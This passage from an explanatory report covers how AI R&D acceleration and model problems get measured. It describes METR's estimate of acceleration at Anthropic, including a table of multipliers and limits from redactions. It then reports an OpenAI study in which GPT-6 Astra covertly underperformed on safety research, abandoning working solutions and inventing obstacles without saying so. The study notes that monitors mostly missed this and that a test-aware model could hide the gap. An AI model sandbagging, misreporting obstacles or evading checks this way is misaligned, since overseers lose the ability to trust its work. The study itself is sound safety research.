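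#### A judgement built on counts

METR's separate estimate of the acceleration relied mainly on an index that combines models' benchmark scores. The figures compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate before then.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
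| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range across methods is at least as wide as the statistical uncertainty within the main method, so someone had to judge which analysis to trust. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved judged a doubling likely.

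Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, but it means that evidence of a dangerous acceleration may be the hardest to publish. METR could share its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

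Outside review can also come late. METR published its review of the August report 16 weeks after the date the report's risk assessment covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the change.

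Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can request its own external review of a risk report. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report. A review requested by a body like this would depend less on the company's choice of reviewer, though the reviewer would still need the company's records, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

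### From an odd observation to a measure

Some problems that staff first notice by judgement can later be counted. In an example from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), staff who used GPT-6 Astra for safety research saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying that it was holding back.

To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16 percent when it was research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which makes it less likely that the safety versions were harder.

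Staff could hardly have found this gap by keeping score in their daily work. On 20 graded items of each kind, Astra would be expected to complete about two of the safety items and three of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing completion rates of 10 and 16 percent, testers would need about 490 independent items under each framing. Staff noticed the problem because of how the model failed, and the count then confirmed the pattern and measured its size.

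The count also helped OpenAI look for a cause, although the company did not find the exact one. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful work, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about a task. OpenAI also said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. A completion rate doesn't show whether a model objected to a task or sabotaged it, so someone still has to read the records.

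OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company can now run the matched tasks on each new model, but a model that recognised them as a test could show no gap on them and still hold back on real safety research.
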